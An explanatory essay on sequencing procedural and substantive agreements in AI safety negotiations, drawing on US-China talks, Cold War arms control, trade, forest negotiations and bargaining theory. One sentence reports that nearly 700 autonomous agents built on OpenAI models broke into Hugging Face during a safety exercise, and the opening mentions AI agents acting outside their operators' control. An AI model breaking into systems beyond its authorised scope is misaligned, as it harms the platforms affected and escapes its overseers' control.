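# Procedure first or substance first: the order of agreements in multilateral AI safety negotiations

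## What counts as a procedural agreement, and what counts as a substantive one?

In AI safety negotiations, governments or AI companies try to agree on how to reduce the dangers of advanced AI systems. These dangers include attacks on infrastructure, help with building weapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) that act outside their operators' control. The resulting agreements differ widely in what they require of the parties. Two governments might agree to meet on AI risk by 30 November. Each then has to send a delegation, but its companies can go on building and releasing models as before. The two governments might instead agree not to allow the deployment of any model that fails a named test, such as one that checks whether the model can break into a power company's control systems unaided. A company may then have to hold back a product it has worked on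 for years, and each government has to worry about whether the other is complying.

The promise to meet is a procedural agreement. Such agreements set out how parties will negotiate or consult, covering who takes part, the agenda, the decision rule and the timetable, but they do not settle what the parties must do. The promise about the test is a substantive agreement because it changes what the parties must do or refrain from doing. Limits on training or deployment are also substantive, as is a duty to admit inspectors.

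Procedural agreements include mandates and rules of procedure. A mandate sets a negotiating body's topic, deadline and intended kind of result. Rules of procedure govern speaking, participation, the agenda and decisions. Many international bodies decide by consensus, which lets any single party block a decision by formally objecting. VanGrasstek's guide for diplomats, *Skills and Techniques for Trade Negotiators* (2022), defines consensus as the absence of objection, so a member that dislikes a text can still let it pass by staying silent.

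An early deliverable is a document or institution that the parties announce at the start of talks, before they have settled the main dispute. Most are procedural, such as a joint statement that opens a dialogue, but some are substantive. In trade negotiations, for example, an "early harvest" is a binding agreement on one topic that the parties put into effect while they are still negotiating the rest of the package.

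An early deliverable can make a later substantive agreement more likely (momentum), or it can make one less likely by satisfying the demand for action (substitution). For example, a minister who has to show voters something after an AI accident can announce a dialogue, and the pressure for a more demanding step may then drop.

### From a meeting date to a limit on conduct

Several kinds of commitment lie between a promise to meet and a ban on deployment. The table orders them roughly by how much they demand. The sample clauses are invented as illustrations.

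| Step | Sample clause | What it costs a party |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting date | The parties will meet on AI risk by 30 November. | Officials' time |
| Agenda | They will discuss cyberattacks and biological weapons, and leave out chip exports. | The chance to raise other complaints |
| Decision rule | The group will adopt texts on AI by consensus. | Power to outvote an opponent |
| Standing body | A joint office of AI testing experts will work all year. | Staff and a budget |
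| Information exchange | Each side will describe how it tests models before release. | Some knowledge of its own methods |
| Reporting duty | Each side will notify the other within a day if an AI agent breaks into a network abroad. | Domestic reporting rules and admissions of failure |
| Verification | Inspectors may check that a developer ran the agreed tests. | Access to laboratories and their secrets |
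| Limit on conduct | Neither side will allow the deployment of a model that fails the agreed test. | A product, and perhaps a lead |

There are real cases near the top of the table. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the U.S. and Chinese governments had promised to meet again by November 2026. In November 2024, a group of governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a standing body through which their testing offices share research and methods.

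The middle steps are partly procedural and partly substantive. Even exchanging information carries some risk, since a government that explains how it tests models for hacking ability also shows a rival what its tests might miss. A reporting duty is much more demanding. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo described what Washington and Beijing would need before they could notify each other of AI incidents. Each government would first have to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would probably need technical staff. So a clause that looks like a rule about communication would require new domestic regulation, and it would oblige companies to report failures to a government that might share them with a competitor's government.

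How far down the table such a clause belongs depends on its wording. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or how much notice each side would give. The investor Stephen Wu raised the same doubt in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asking whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. If neither side has to use the channel, agreeing to set it up is close to agreeing on a meeting date. It would become a duty if the agreement specified which incidents must be reported and by when.

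For the entries at the bottom of the table, legal form is a poor guide to whether an agreement is substantive. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This reads like a limit on conduct, but MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, pointed out that there was no formal agreement and that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. The diplomats had bargained over the timing and setting of the announcement. If both countries would have kept humans in charge anyway, the statement didn't change their behaviour.

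A spoken limit is even harder to classify as procedural or substantive. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the leaders' November 2026 meeting in China that they had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the talks included this promise. Without a text, it is hard to tell which decisions it covers or what would break it.

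### Why the line is disputed

Diplomats fight over procedure because it can settle part of the substance in advance. Suppose ten governments are negotiating a cap on the computing power that a company may use to train one model, and nine of them want it. The cap passes if the rule is a three-quarters vote, but under consensus the tenth government can block it or demand a weaker cap in exchange for not objecting.

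Procedural rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO) have affected the substance of its negotiations. Its founding agreement allows members to vote when they cannot reach consensus, yet they take virtually all significant decisions by consensus. VanGrasstek recounted that some members used the resulting leverage to limit which issues the Doha Round, the trade talks that began in 2001, would cover. The WTO also bundles topics, so that members agree on nothing until they agree on everything. He judged that this rule encouraged bolder bargains when governments were ambitious, but made "no agreement" the easy way out when ambitions were low.

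An agenda can favour one side just as much. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted the US-China talks to cover a short list of technical risks and to exclude American export controls on chips, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to restrict its open-source models (models that anyone may download and modify). Their stated aim, to keep the talks on problems that both sides recognise, is reasonable, but the agenda also leaves each government's existing policy on the excluded subjects in place. A Chinese negotiator who regards chip controls as the main issue would see that agenda as a loss before the first session.

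Even the word for the meeting matters, because a mandate to "exchange views" settles the argument over limits, at least for a while, in favour of those who want none yet. MacCarthy and Schonander argued that the talks should be a regular exchange of practices and in no sense a negotiation, with red lines and release restrictions left until the parties had built some trust. They were answering Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wanted the talks to aim for agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries.

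Giving a delegation a seat and a nameplate can amount to recognition. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, takes part in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum as "Chinese Taipei" because Beijing objects to any title that implies statehood. The founders of an AI body who wanted to include Taiwan would have to deal with that dispute before anyone discussed a model. The choice of delegates can also affect what gets discussed. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts to a US-China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

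The opposite mistake is to assume that parties who use the same words have agreed on substance. In *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, Liu compared the two governments' accounts of their May 2026 summit and found that both claimed stability but meant different things by it. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Something similar happened with AI in September. The Straits Times noted that the White House announced the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI".

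The distinction is still useful. An agreement is substantive to the extent that it obliges a party to act differently outside the talks. One that creates no such obligation is procedural, even if it heavily favours one side.

### Who negotiates, and what divides them

States negotiate over AI in United Nations bodies, where there are many parties and a single objection can often block a text. The talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva are the longest-running case. Rival governments also negotiate in pairs, as the United States and China do. Competing companies negotiate with one another too, especially the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. An agreement among some of these companies does not bind the others.

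The deepest dispute is over whether to limit the capability of AI systems or the pace of their development at all. Before the September summit, Donald Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping spoke of keeping AI development "always under human control". The two remarks are compatible only while no one specifies what control would require. In November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

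Parties that accept some restraint still differ over its legal force. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted neither a binding treaty nor shared norms from the US-China talks, and thought any wider forum should stay strictly non-regulatory. A government that fears being cheated has reason to want a written duty with consequences for breaking it. Such a duty raises the problem of verification, or how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. An outsider cannot easily tell what models are being trained in a data centre, and an inspector allowed inside could learn commercial and military secrets. Triolo raised a milder version of this problem even for an incident channel, telling VOA that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

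Lastly, a limit rarely burdens every party equally. A freeze on further training preserves the gap between leader and follower, while a cap on capability lets the follower catch up to the cap. McGuire has said that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so China has reason to dislike a freeze and the United States has reason to dislike a cap. A company can also restrain itself without waiting for an agreement, but it then bears the burden alone, while its rivals can use the time to develop their own models. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and would not be released publicly.

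### How to tell momentum from substitution

Given a dispute of this kind, does an early procedural document make a settlement more likely or less likely?

A later substantive agreement that visibly draws on the early document would be evidence of momentum. The negotiators might reach it in the body they set up at the start, use definitions their experts worked out there, or win over a government that had objected until it saw the other side's test results. If pressure falls and people trace the fall to the document, that would be evidence of substitution. For example, officials might answer calls for a limit by pointing to the dialogue, legislators might put their bills aside, and the parties might renew the meeting date every year while demand for anything stronger fades.

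The order of events proves little by itself. Trade ministers opened the Uruguay Round in 1986 with a declaration that set its terms, and the round ended by creating the WTO, which nobody had contemplated at the launch. Governments tried to repeat that success by launching the Doha Round in 2001 with some fundamental issues unresolved, but by 2022 the talks had made almost no progress for nearly two decades. VanGrasstek warned that countries that care more about launching negotiations than about where they lead may merely "postpone a showdown". Doha fits that warning, but it would count as substitution only if governments could have reached a better bargain, then or later, without that launch.

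This is why any verdict requires an estimate of what would have happened without the document. Negotiation theorists use the term "zone of possible agreement" for the range of outcomes that every party prefers to no deal. In VanGrasstek's example, a seller will take no less than $18 for a watch and a buyer will pay no more than $28, so any price in between would work. If the buyer's limit were $15, there would be no zone, and a promise to meet again next week could not have displaced a sale. According to VOA, McGuire thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. If he was right, the incident channel did not displace a stronger deal, at least for the time being. Anyone who calls it substitution has to show that a stronger deal was available, or that continued pressure would have made one available.

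Claims of momentum also need careful testing, because governments that already want a limit are likely to sign both an early document and a later treaty, and the first may have contributed nothing to the second. The best available checks are comparisons with similar disputes that had no early document, and records of what each party demanded and offered before and after it signed. Suppose that in 2027 the United States and China both require AI companies to report serious incidents and agree on a threshold for warning each other. The September 2026 channel could be the cause, but the reporting laws might have followed solely from an incident earlier that year, when nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Drafts and testimony showing that officials wrote the laws to make the channel work would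 support the momentum explanation. That explanation would be much weaker if the bills were already moving before the summit.

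## Why would negotiators settle procedure first?

Harold Saunders, an American diplomat, worked on the 1970s negotiations that led to the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel. In Bendahmane and McDonald's *International Negotiation* (1984), the record of a State Department conference, he argued that persuading enemies to negotiate often takes longer than reaching agreement once they have started. He divided the process into four stages: defining the problem, committing to a negotiated settlement, arranging the negotiation, and negotiating. Scholars call the first three stages prenegotiation.

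Most procedural agreements belong to the arranging stage, which Saunders said can last for months or even years. In VanGrasstek's training exercise on this stage, four countries have agreed in principle to negotiate a free-trade agreement, and trainees bargain over the disputed wording of the document that will launch the talks.

In Saunders's model, the political commitment comes before the procedural text. Leaders commit once they judge that the present situation no longer serves them, that they could live with some available settlement, and that the balance of power allows a fair one. They rarely reach these judgements because of a document. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, went to war in 1973 partly to draw the United States and the Soviet Union into diplomacy. He later flew to Jerusalem and told the Israeli parliament that he accepted Israel as a state.

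Janice Gross Stein's edited volume *Getting to the Table* (1989) made prenegotiation a subject of its own. The political scientist I. William Zartman, a contributor, treated prenegotiation as the opening phase of a negotiation, in which the parties estimate the risks of talking, choose who will take part, build support at home and find out whether the other side would return a concession. Stein treated it as a separate process that sets the boundaries of any later negotiation and can be useful even if none follows. For example, a government might open exploratory talks to calm an ally or learn a rival's plans. In her view, a procedural agreement that leads to no treaty may still have given its signers what they wanted.

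Zartman and Maureen Berman had earlier divided negotiation into diagnosis, formula and detail in *The Practical Negotiator* (1982). During diagnosis, each party works out what the problem is and what the other side wants. The parties then look for a formula, a principle to build a bargain on. For Egypt and Israel, the formula was territory in exchange for security. The parties settle details last, such as where a border runs and when troops leave. The psychologist Dean Pruitt told the State Department conference that negotiators need these stages because people cannot think about every issue at once. Zartman added that the stages overlap, since negotiators keep diagnosing the problem while they search for a formula and test the formula while they settle details.

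A formula defines the kind of substantive bargain the parties will make. Two governments can agree on dates, a chair and an agenda without a formula. The sequence of diagnosis, formula and detail is therefore a much stronger argument for settling principles before details than for signing a meeting schedule before anyone has found a principle.

### What early talks can achieve

Exploratory talks let a government learn what the other side could accept before either has made an offer. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, spent more than a week flying between Israel and Syria without presenting a text or a map. Saunders explained that Kissinger wanted the two sides to share a picture of the settlement first, because arguments over words would otherwise obscure the real disagreements. A wrong guess at this point does little harm, because a party that dismisses an idea in conversation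 has not rejected a formal offer, and the party that raised the idea can deny it to critics at home.

Learning about the other side's priorities can also improve the deal for everyone. Bendahmane and McDonald included a classroom exercise in which a city and its police union bargain over salaries, vacation, patrol cars and the fate of 14 suspended officers. Some pairs of players reach a contract that is better for both sides than another pair's. Pairs do worse when they fail to notice that an issue matters much more to one side than to the other, because they miss a possible trade.

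However, information that is easy to give is also less reliable. VanGrasstek noted that negotiators may be less than candid about what they can accept. Negotiators may also spend the early talks on the wrong task. Saunders thought the parties needed a common definition of the problem before they could negotiate seriously. William Ury, a negotiation scholar at Harvard, objected that Egypt and Israel reached agreement because they defined the problem differently. Egypt cared about sovereignty and Israel about security, so each could give the other what it wanted most. If Ury was right, two governments could agree on a test for AI models even if one feared cyberattacks and the other feared losing control of its own systems.

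Repeated meetings also give each government a staff who know the subject and their foreign counterparts. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and agreed on a design for a system to detect nuclear tests, with 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and ten ships. When their governments began negotiating a test ban that October, they shared a technical vocabulary, which made a treaty easier to write. Then data from new American underground tests cast doubt on the design, and the talks stalled because the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

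Some negotiators value good relations more than any single agreement. Roger Fisher, who directed Harvard's negotiation project, thought this was probably right for almost any international negotiation, although he warned against making concessions to repair a bad relationship. In a talk published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, the speaker called it a fallacy that arms-control talks improve political relations or that the process matters as much as the substance. The speaker blamed decades of process for gaps in American missile defence and nuclear forces, but also objected to arms limits themselves, so people who want limits on AI need not accept the whole complaint. But Saunders himself recalled that American officials in the 1970s did not expect to solve the Palestinian question. They valued the peace process partly because it helped them manage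 the conflict and build closer ties with Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Israel. A process with such benefits can continue for years without a settlement.

A public start to negotiations also makes withdrawal visible. Zartman described a "moment of seriousness" at which parties see that a joint solution is possible, and said that they often declare their commitment to reaching one before they know its details. Suppose a government values a proposed limit at 5 and its freedom to build without limits at 7, so it would normally walk away. If leaving a publicised process would damage its alliances and lose it votes, and this would reduce the value of leaving by 3, to 4, the government does better to accept the limit.

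The government can also stay in the talks and agree to nothing, which weakens this argument. It avoids the penalty for leaving and remains free to build for as long as the talks last. To deter stalling as well, the other parties need a deadline or some way to show outsiders who is holding up the work. Zartman saw a different danger near the end of a negotiation. Once both sides value the agreement they have nearly reached, each is tempted to slip in an extra demand, because the other is unlikely to let the talks collapse over it.

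The last argument for starting early concerns fair rules. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people agree on rules more easily when they do not know whom the rules will favour, a condition they called a veil of uncertainty. For example, two governments might be considering a panel of neutral experts to judge accusations that one country's AI agents attacked the other's networks. Each government would gain 6 from the panel when it makes an accusation and lose 4 when it faces one. If each expects to be on either side equally often, the panel is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 to both, and both accept it. The day after an attack, the accused government expects to lose 4 and refuses.

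More generally, a government with a chance *p* of being the accuser accepts the panel when 6*p* is greater than 4(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 0.4. A country whose companies run most of the world's AI agents might put its chance at 0.3 and refuse from the start. The argument is therefore weak when parties already know their positions. It also fails if the rules are easy to reopen, since whoever loses under them will ask for new ones.

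Albin (2002) applied a related concern with fairness to global public goods, which benefit countries whether or not they pay for them. She emphasized who sets the agenda, who has a seat and how the talks proceed. Druckman and Wagner (2016), in *Justice and Negotiation*, reviewed experiments that give some support to settling such questions early. The psychologist John Thibaut found in 1968 that bargainers tended to sign protective contracts when their interests conflicted sharply. But these contracts guaranteed a fair division, so they settled part of the substance. In other experiments, procedure influenced people's judgements of fairness more when they learned about it before they learned the outcome.

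### Do fairer procedures produce better agreements?

Cecilia Albin and the psychologist Daniel Druckman looked for the same effect in real negotiations. *Procedures matter* (2014) compared 22 trade negotiations, and a companion study, *Bargaining over Weapons*, covered 20 arms-control negotiations. The pair later used the same approach on 20 environmental negotiations.

They defined fair procedure by four principles: balanced representation, fair treatment (including a chance to be heard), openness about how decisions are made, and freedom to accept or refuse the result. For the environmental cases, two coders read histories of each negotiation and judged whether each principle had helped or hindered the talks, and how much. The scores ran from 0 for a strong negative influence to 3 for a strong positive one. The coders also scored the effectiveness of each negotiation on five points:

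- how many issues the parties resolved;
- how long they took;
- how widely they supported the agreement;
- how fully the agreement dealt with the issues;
- how far it created joint gains.

The results differed by subject and by the number of parties.

| Subject | Talks between two or a few parties | Large multilateral talks |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Very strong positive link between fair procedure and effectiveness | Very strong positive link |
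| Arms control | Strong positive link, due largely to half of the ten cases | No strong link |
| Environment | No significant link, but a negative one (−0.67) after controlling for the fairness of the proposed terms | Correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match |

The arms-control results are probably the closest comparison for AI, but they are also the least settled. They suggest that fair procedure might matter in talks between the United States and China, though the evidence comes mainly from five negotiations. They give little reason to expect fair procedure to keep a large multilateral conference from failing. The trade and environmental results are more encouraging about large conferences, but those negotiations usually raise fewer worries about military secrets and surprise attacks.

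None of these correlations shows that fair procedure caused the success. Governments that badly want a deal have good reason both to treat each other fairly and to settle, so their shared interest could explain the correlations. Causation could also run the other way. When talks are going well, a powerful government risks little by being open and letting others speak, while a government that is losing may call the same rules unfair. Druckman and Wagner acknowledged possible reverse causation and described some precautions. Albin and Druckman used separate material to code fairness and varied the order in which coders scored fairness and effectiveness. These steps reduce bias in the scoring, but they cannot rule out a common cause of both fairness and success.

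The correlation may also come partly from how the environmental cases were scored. Coders who judge how far a principle helped the talks have already judged how successful the talks were. The measures overlap too, because many parties are likely to support an agreement that every party was free to refuse.

Laboratory studies have not fully established whether a fair process causes better agreements. Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler, in *Procedural justice in negotiation*, had pairs of people play lawyers in a dispute between a homeowner and a contractor over a swimming pool. Those who rated the process as fairer were more willing to accept the agreement. In a second version, which offered more room for joint gains, pairs with a fairer process also disclosed more information and reached better joint results. The researchers called both studies correlational. People who were already getting on well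 may have rated the process highly and also struck better deals.

A larger limitation is that these studies measured how fair a negotiation was, not whether the parties settled its procedure first. Negotiators can work out fair rules during the talks or agree to unfair ones at the start. Druckman and Wagner noted that researchers had not explored how agreements made before talks affect which principles of fair procedure are chosen to guide them. They also warned of "false justice", in which a powerful party lets weaker ones speak but never considers what they say. This could happen even under a rule that guarantees every delegation ten minutes to speak.

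### Three Cold War cases

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963 setting up the hotline, a direct teletype link between their capitals for use in a crisis. Like the planned US-China incident channel, it was a procedural agreement. Less than seven weeks later, on 5 August, the two countries and Britain agreed to a binding limit by signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

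The dates make it unlikely that the hotline produced the treaty. President Kennedy announced on 10 June that the three governments would hold high-level test-ban talks in Moscow, ten days before the hotline memorandum was signed. The hotline did not start working until 30 August, after the treaty was signed. The deadlock ended with a decision to leave out underground tests, which Washington said it could not verify without inspections on Soviet soil. The United States and Britain had proposed such a partial ban in August 1962, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly accepted one on 2 July 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders and shown how slowly their messages travelled, which gave them a reason to want both the hotline and the treaty. The memorandum may have added a little goodwill, but the political decision to accept a partial ban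 explains much more.

The three governments had been arguing about a test ban since 1958, and by 1963 they knew which parts of the problem they could not solve. They then agreed on the treaty's text in ten days. Fisher held up the treaty as a model of fast negotiation because of those ten days, but they covered only the final talks.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) offer better evidence that an early text can help. They opened in November 1969 and soon stalled over the order of topics. The Soviet Union wanted to limit anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads, first and offensive missiles later. The United States, worried about the growing Soviet missile force, did not want to limit defences alone. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and, together with it, agree on "certain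 measures" to limit offensive weapons.

A year later, on 26 May 1972, the two governments signed two agreements that followed this plan. The ABM Treaty restricted each side to two defended areas with no more than 100 launchers each. An Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years. Each government had given something up in the 1971 statement, although it looks like an order of work. Moscow dropped its demand for a separate ABM deal, and Washington accepted that broad limits on offensive weapons would have to wait. The statement therefore contained what Zartman calls a formula.

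A political decision did come first. Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, worked out the statement in secret while the official delegations were meeting elsewhere. Their leaders already wanted an agreement, but it was the statement that settled how to link the two kinds of weapon. It probably contributed to what followed, even though it left open whether the freeze would cover missiles on submarines, which the two sides had to bargain over the following spring. Fred Iklé, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1973 to 1977, traced the causes further back. He told the State Department conference that decisions under President Johnson, who left office before the talks opened, had shaped SALT's structure, categories and outcome.

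The preparations for the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe were longer and more detailed. Diplomats from Europe, the United States and Canada met near Helsinki from November 1972 to June 1973. They agreed that every state would take part as an equal and that the conference would decide by consensus. They also wrote mandates for its committees, which caused the hardest arguments. The Soviet Union mainly wanted the conference to confirm Europe's post-war borders. Western governments wanted it to discuss human rights and the freer movement of people and information, and they would not agree to open it until the mandates covered those subjects.

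Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975. It affirmed existing frontiers and respect for human rights, included promises on family reunification and the work of journalists, and called for notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The Act was not a treaty, so its promises were political rather than legal.

Earlier bargains had made the conference possible. West Germany had accepted the existing borders in treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland in 1970. In 1971, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union had reached an agreement on Berlin, which NATO governments had required before starting preparatory talks. These bargains help explain the clauses on frontiers, but not why a Soviet government signed clauses on human rights and journalists. Moscow accepted those subjects in the mandates to get its conference, and Western delegates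 could then insist on them during almost two years of drafting in Geneva. The preparatory text helped secure those clauses because it contained substantive choices and Moscow badly wanted to reach the next stage.

Without that incentive, careful preparation achieved much less. From January to June 1973, many of the same governments held preparatory talks in Vienna on reducing NATO and Warsaw Pact forces in central Europe. They settled who would take part and opened the negotiation that October. The two sides spent years disputing how many troops the Warsaw Pact had in the region and ended the talks in February 1989 without a treaty.

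## When does an early document take the place of the real agreement?

The Vienna talks on troops in central Europe never produced a treaty, but they helped governments that wanted to keep their troops where they were. In May 1971 Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, proposed halving the American force in Europe. The Nixon administration answered that Washington should not give away troops it could trade for Soviet withdrawals. The Senate rejected the proposal by 61 votes to 36, though it might have done so without that argument. Once the talks opened in 1973, officials could use the same argument against every later call for cuts.

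### Negotiating without wanting an agreement

Fred Iklé, the arms-control official who traced SALT's structure back to the Johnson years, called such benefits "side effects" in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964). The term covers anything a party gains from negotiating other than an agreement. A government may want publicity for its peaceful intentions, time to finish a weapon, or a better idea of what its opponent can do. Most negotiations, including sincere ones, have side effects, but in some they are the main purpose.

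Negotiating for a side effect rather than an agreement can be harmless, as when two hostile governments talk mainly to stay in contact. It is dangerous when one side wants a settlement and the other gains by preventing one. In early November 1956, Soviet generals discussed withdrawing their troops from Hungary with a delegation led by the Hungarian defence minister, Pál Maléter. Soviet security officers arrested him at the talks on the night of 3 November, and the Soviet army attacked Budapest within hours.

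Stalling is usually harder to recognise. Suppose a government knows that its leading AI company will release a powerful model in eight months. It could propose a year of expert talks on a release test, expecting other governments to hold back their own laws in the meantime. Its delegates could attend every session without intending to accept a test.

Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv (2013), in *False Negotiations*, studied this behaviour in an experiment with 38 students. In each of 19 pairs, one student played a technology company that wanted a $400 million grant to expand a factory. The other played a government ministry that wanted to pay less and make the company hire local workers. They negotiated by instant message in three 20-minute sessions over a week.

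Ten of the companies did best by reaching an agreement. The other nine learned that the ministry's negotiator would soon retire and be replaced by someone more generous, so they did best by reaching no agreement, provided that the ministry did not lose patience and give the permit to a competitor. The researchers did not suggest any tactics.

Nine of the ten sincere companies reached an agreement, compared with two of the nine that had a reason to stall. The payoffs made a gap likely, so the companies' behavior is more interesting than the gap itself.

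| Company's behaviour | Sincere companies | Companies with a reason to stall |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before the first concrete offer | 17 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Average number of messages about the actual terms | 16.6 | 8.0 |
| Average number of appeals to outside constraints, such as shareholders | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Average number of statements about cooperation or wanting a deal | 2.2 | 5.4 |
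| Used a representative who had no power to sign | 0 of 10 | 4 of 9 |

The stallers talked less about the terms and more about their commitment to a deal, and their partners apparently didn't realise they were stalling. Ministry players rated, on a five-point scale, how far their partner wanted no agreement at all. The average was 2.2 for stallers and 2.0 for sincere companies, which was not a significant difference. The ministry players did find the stallers more frustrating and less professional. Most still negotiated with them to the end, although they would have earned more by breaking off earlier, and breaking off became less valuable as the talks went on. A government in their position might have a national AI law ready, or a smaller agreement with willing allies, that becomes less useful with each month of waiting.

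The experiment had only nine stalling pairs, too few to show that people are generally unable to detect stalling, and some of the differences in behaviour barely reached statistical significance. The companies were given their motive, so the results don't show how often real governments stall. Diplomats, unlike the students, can consult intelligence reports and records of earlier talks. One of the warning signs is also weaker evidence of stalling in diplomacy, because delegates often need approval from their capital before they can sign.

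Glozman and colleagues suggested Iran's nuclear talks as a possible real case. Hassan Rouhani, who later became president, led Iran's side in talks with European governments from 2003 to 2005. He said of that period that "by creating a calm environment, we were able to complete the work on Isfahan", a nuclear site. But Rouhani was defending himself against critics at home who thought he had conceded too much, which gave him a reason to exaggerate. Iran also suspended uranium enrichment during the talks, so the Europeans got something of substance while Iran gained time.

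### Institutions with nothing to decide

Parties can also produce a substitute without deceiving one another, when they know they disagree but want something to show for their work. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls the results "empty institutions", and his main example is the United Nations Forum on Forests.

At the 1992 Earth Summit, several Western governments wanted a binding convention on forests. Malaysia and India led the opposition, and the summit adopted a set of non-binding principles instead. Two temporary UN bodies continued the discussion until 2000 but did not agree on a convention either. Governments then created the UN Forum on Forests, which is open to every UN member. It can hold sessions, review reports and recommend policies, but it cannot require a country to protect its forests. *Hostage to Norms* (Dimitrov, 2005) describes it as a hollow entity that governments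 deliberately deprived of decision-making powers.

Dimitrov explained this odd choice partly by a norm that governments should deal with environmental problems together. The Forum let governments avoid both walking away from the talks, which would have openly broken the norm, and a treaty that might have restricted logging and the clearing of land for farms.

In an interview for the Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), he also said that such a body can do damage because states use it as an excuse to claim that they don't need anything else.

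The forest case supports his explanation of why governments create empty institutions more strongly than his claim about what those institutions prevent. Negotiators had failed for eight years to agree on a convention before the Forum existed, so the Forum did not displace a treaty that was ready to sign. It could still have displaced one later, but showing that would require evidence that governments came to favour a convention and then dropped the idea because the Forum seemed sufficient.

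Pressure for action also continued outside the Forum. From 2007, climate negotiators developed a separate scheme to pay developing countries for reducing deforestation. IISD (2024), the news service of an environmental think tank, reported from an event at the Forum's nineteenth session that international forest governance had helped to reduce deforestation rates. It credited forest agreements and programmes as a whole, so the Forum's own contribution is unclear.

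In the interview, Dimitrov also cited the Copenhagen Accord, a non-binding climate text from 2009 that he considered empty. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement six years later, so the accord evidently did not end the demand for something stronger.

### Why governments bargain harder over lasting agreements

A vague document may also result from a problem that would have blocked a stronger agreement anyway. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, explained how this could happen with a model in which two governments first bargain over which deal to adopt and then have to keep it.

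In the second stage, each government gains for a while if it cheats and the other does not. Once the other side detects the cheating, both stop cooperating for good. Keeping the deal is therefore more attractive when:

- cheating brings a small gain;
- the other side would detect it quickly;
- a breakdown would be costly;
- the governments care a great deal about future years.

If governments expect cheating to ruin any deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. Fearon predicted that they would instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. A weak first agreement on AI may therefore reflect a lack of verification. Pressing for a stronger text would not help much until inspectors could find out what was happening inside a data centre. Early talks about that problem would be useful even if they set no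 limits on AI.

In the first stage of the model, two governments have two workable deals available, and each prefers a different one. Each can accept the other's choice now or hold out and hope that the other gives in, but both are worse off without a deal while they wait. If they expect the deal to last and care about the distant future, getting better terms matters more, so holding out becomes more attractive. Concern for the future can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even though it also makes the agreement easier to enforce.

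Fearon derived a formula for the average delay when the two governments do not settle at once:

**delay in years = *g* / (*d* × (1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *g*))**

Here *g* is the yearly difference between getting the better and the worse deal, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two governments' yearly costs of having no deal, and *d* is the discount rate, or how much less they care about each later year. In Fearon's example, *g* is 1, each government's cost is 5 and *d* is 10 per cent. The average delay is then 1 / (0.1 × 10), or one year, and the governments reach agreement within a year about 63 per cent of the time. With a discount rate of 2 per cent, the average delay would be five years.

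Governments could fight over the design of a permanent AI organisation before anyone proposes a limit. If its voting rule will govern decisions for decades, they have reason to fight over the rule almost as hard as over the limits themselves. They have less reason to fight over a temporary working group. Fearon found that the same logic applies to agreements with a known end date. Governments should, on average, reach these agreements sooner when the benefits will last for less time. The five-year term of the 1972 freeze on missile launchers fits this prediction, although the governments chose a temporary freeze partly because they had not finished negotiating a fuller treaty.

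The model allows only two deals, so it leaves out compromise. Fearon acknowledged that when negotiators can make any offer and know each other's priorities, standard models usually predict immediate agreement. When they don't know each other's priorities, a government may hold out to show that it can live without a deal, but the predictions vary from model to model. He also listed other causes of delay, including technical disputes and the time it takes to build support at home. All of these are likely in AI negotiations, so a long delay would not by itself confirm his explanation.

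### Settling issues one at a time

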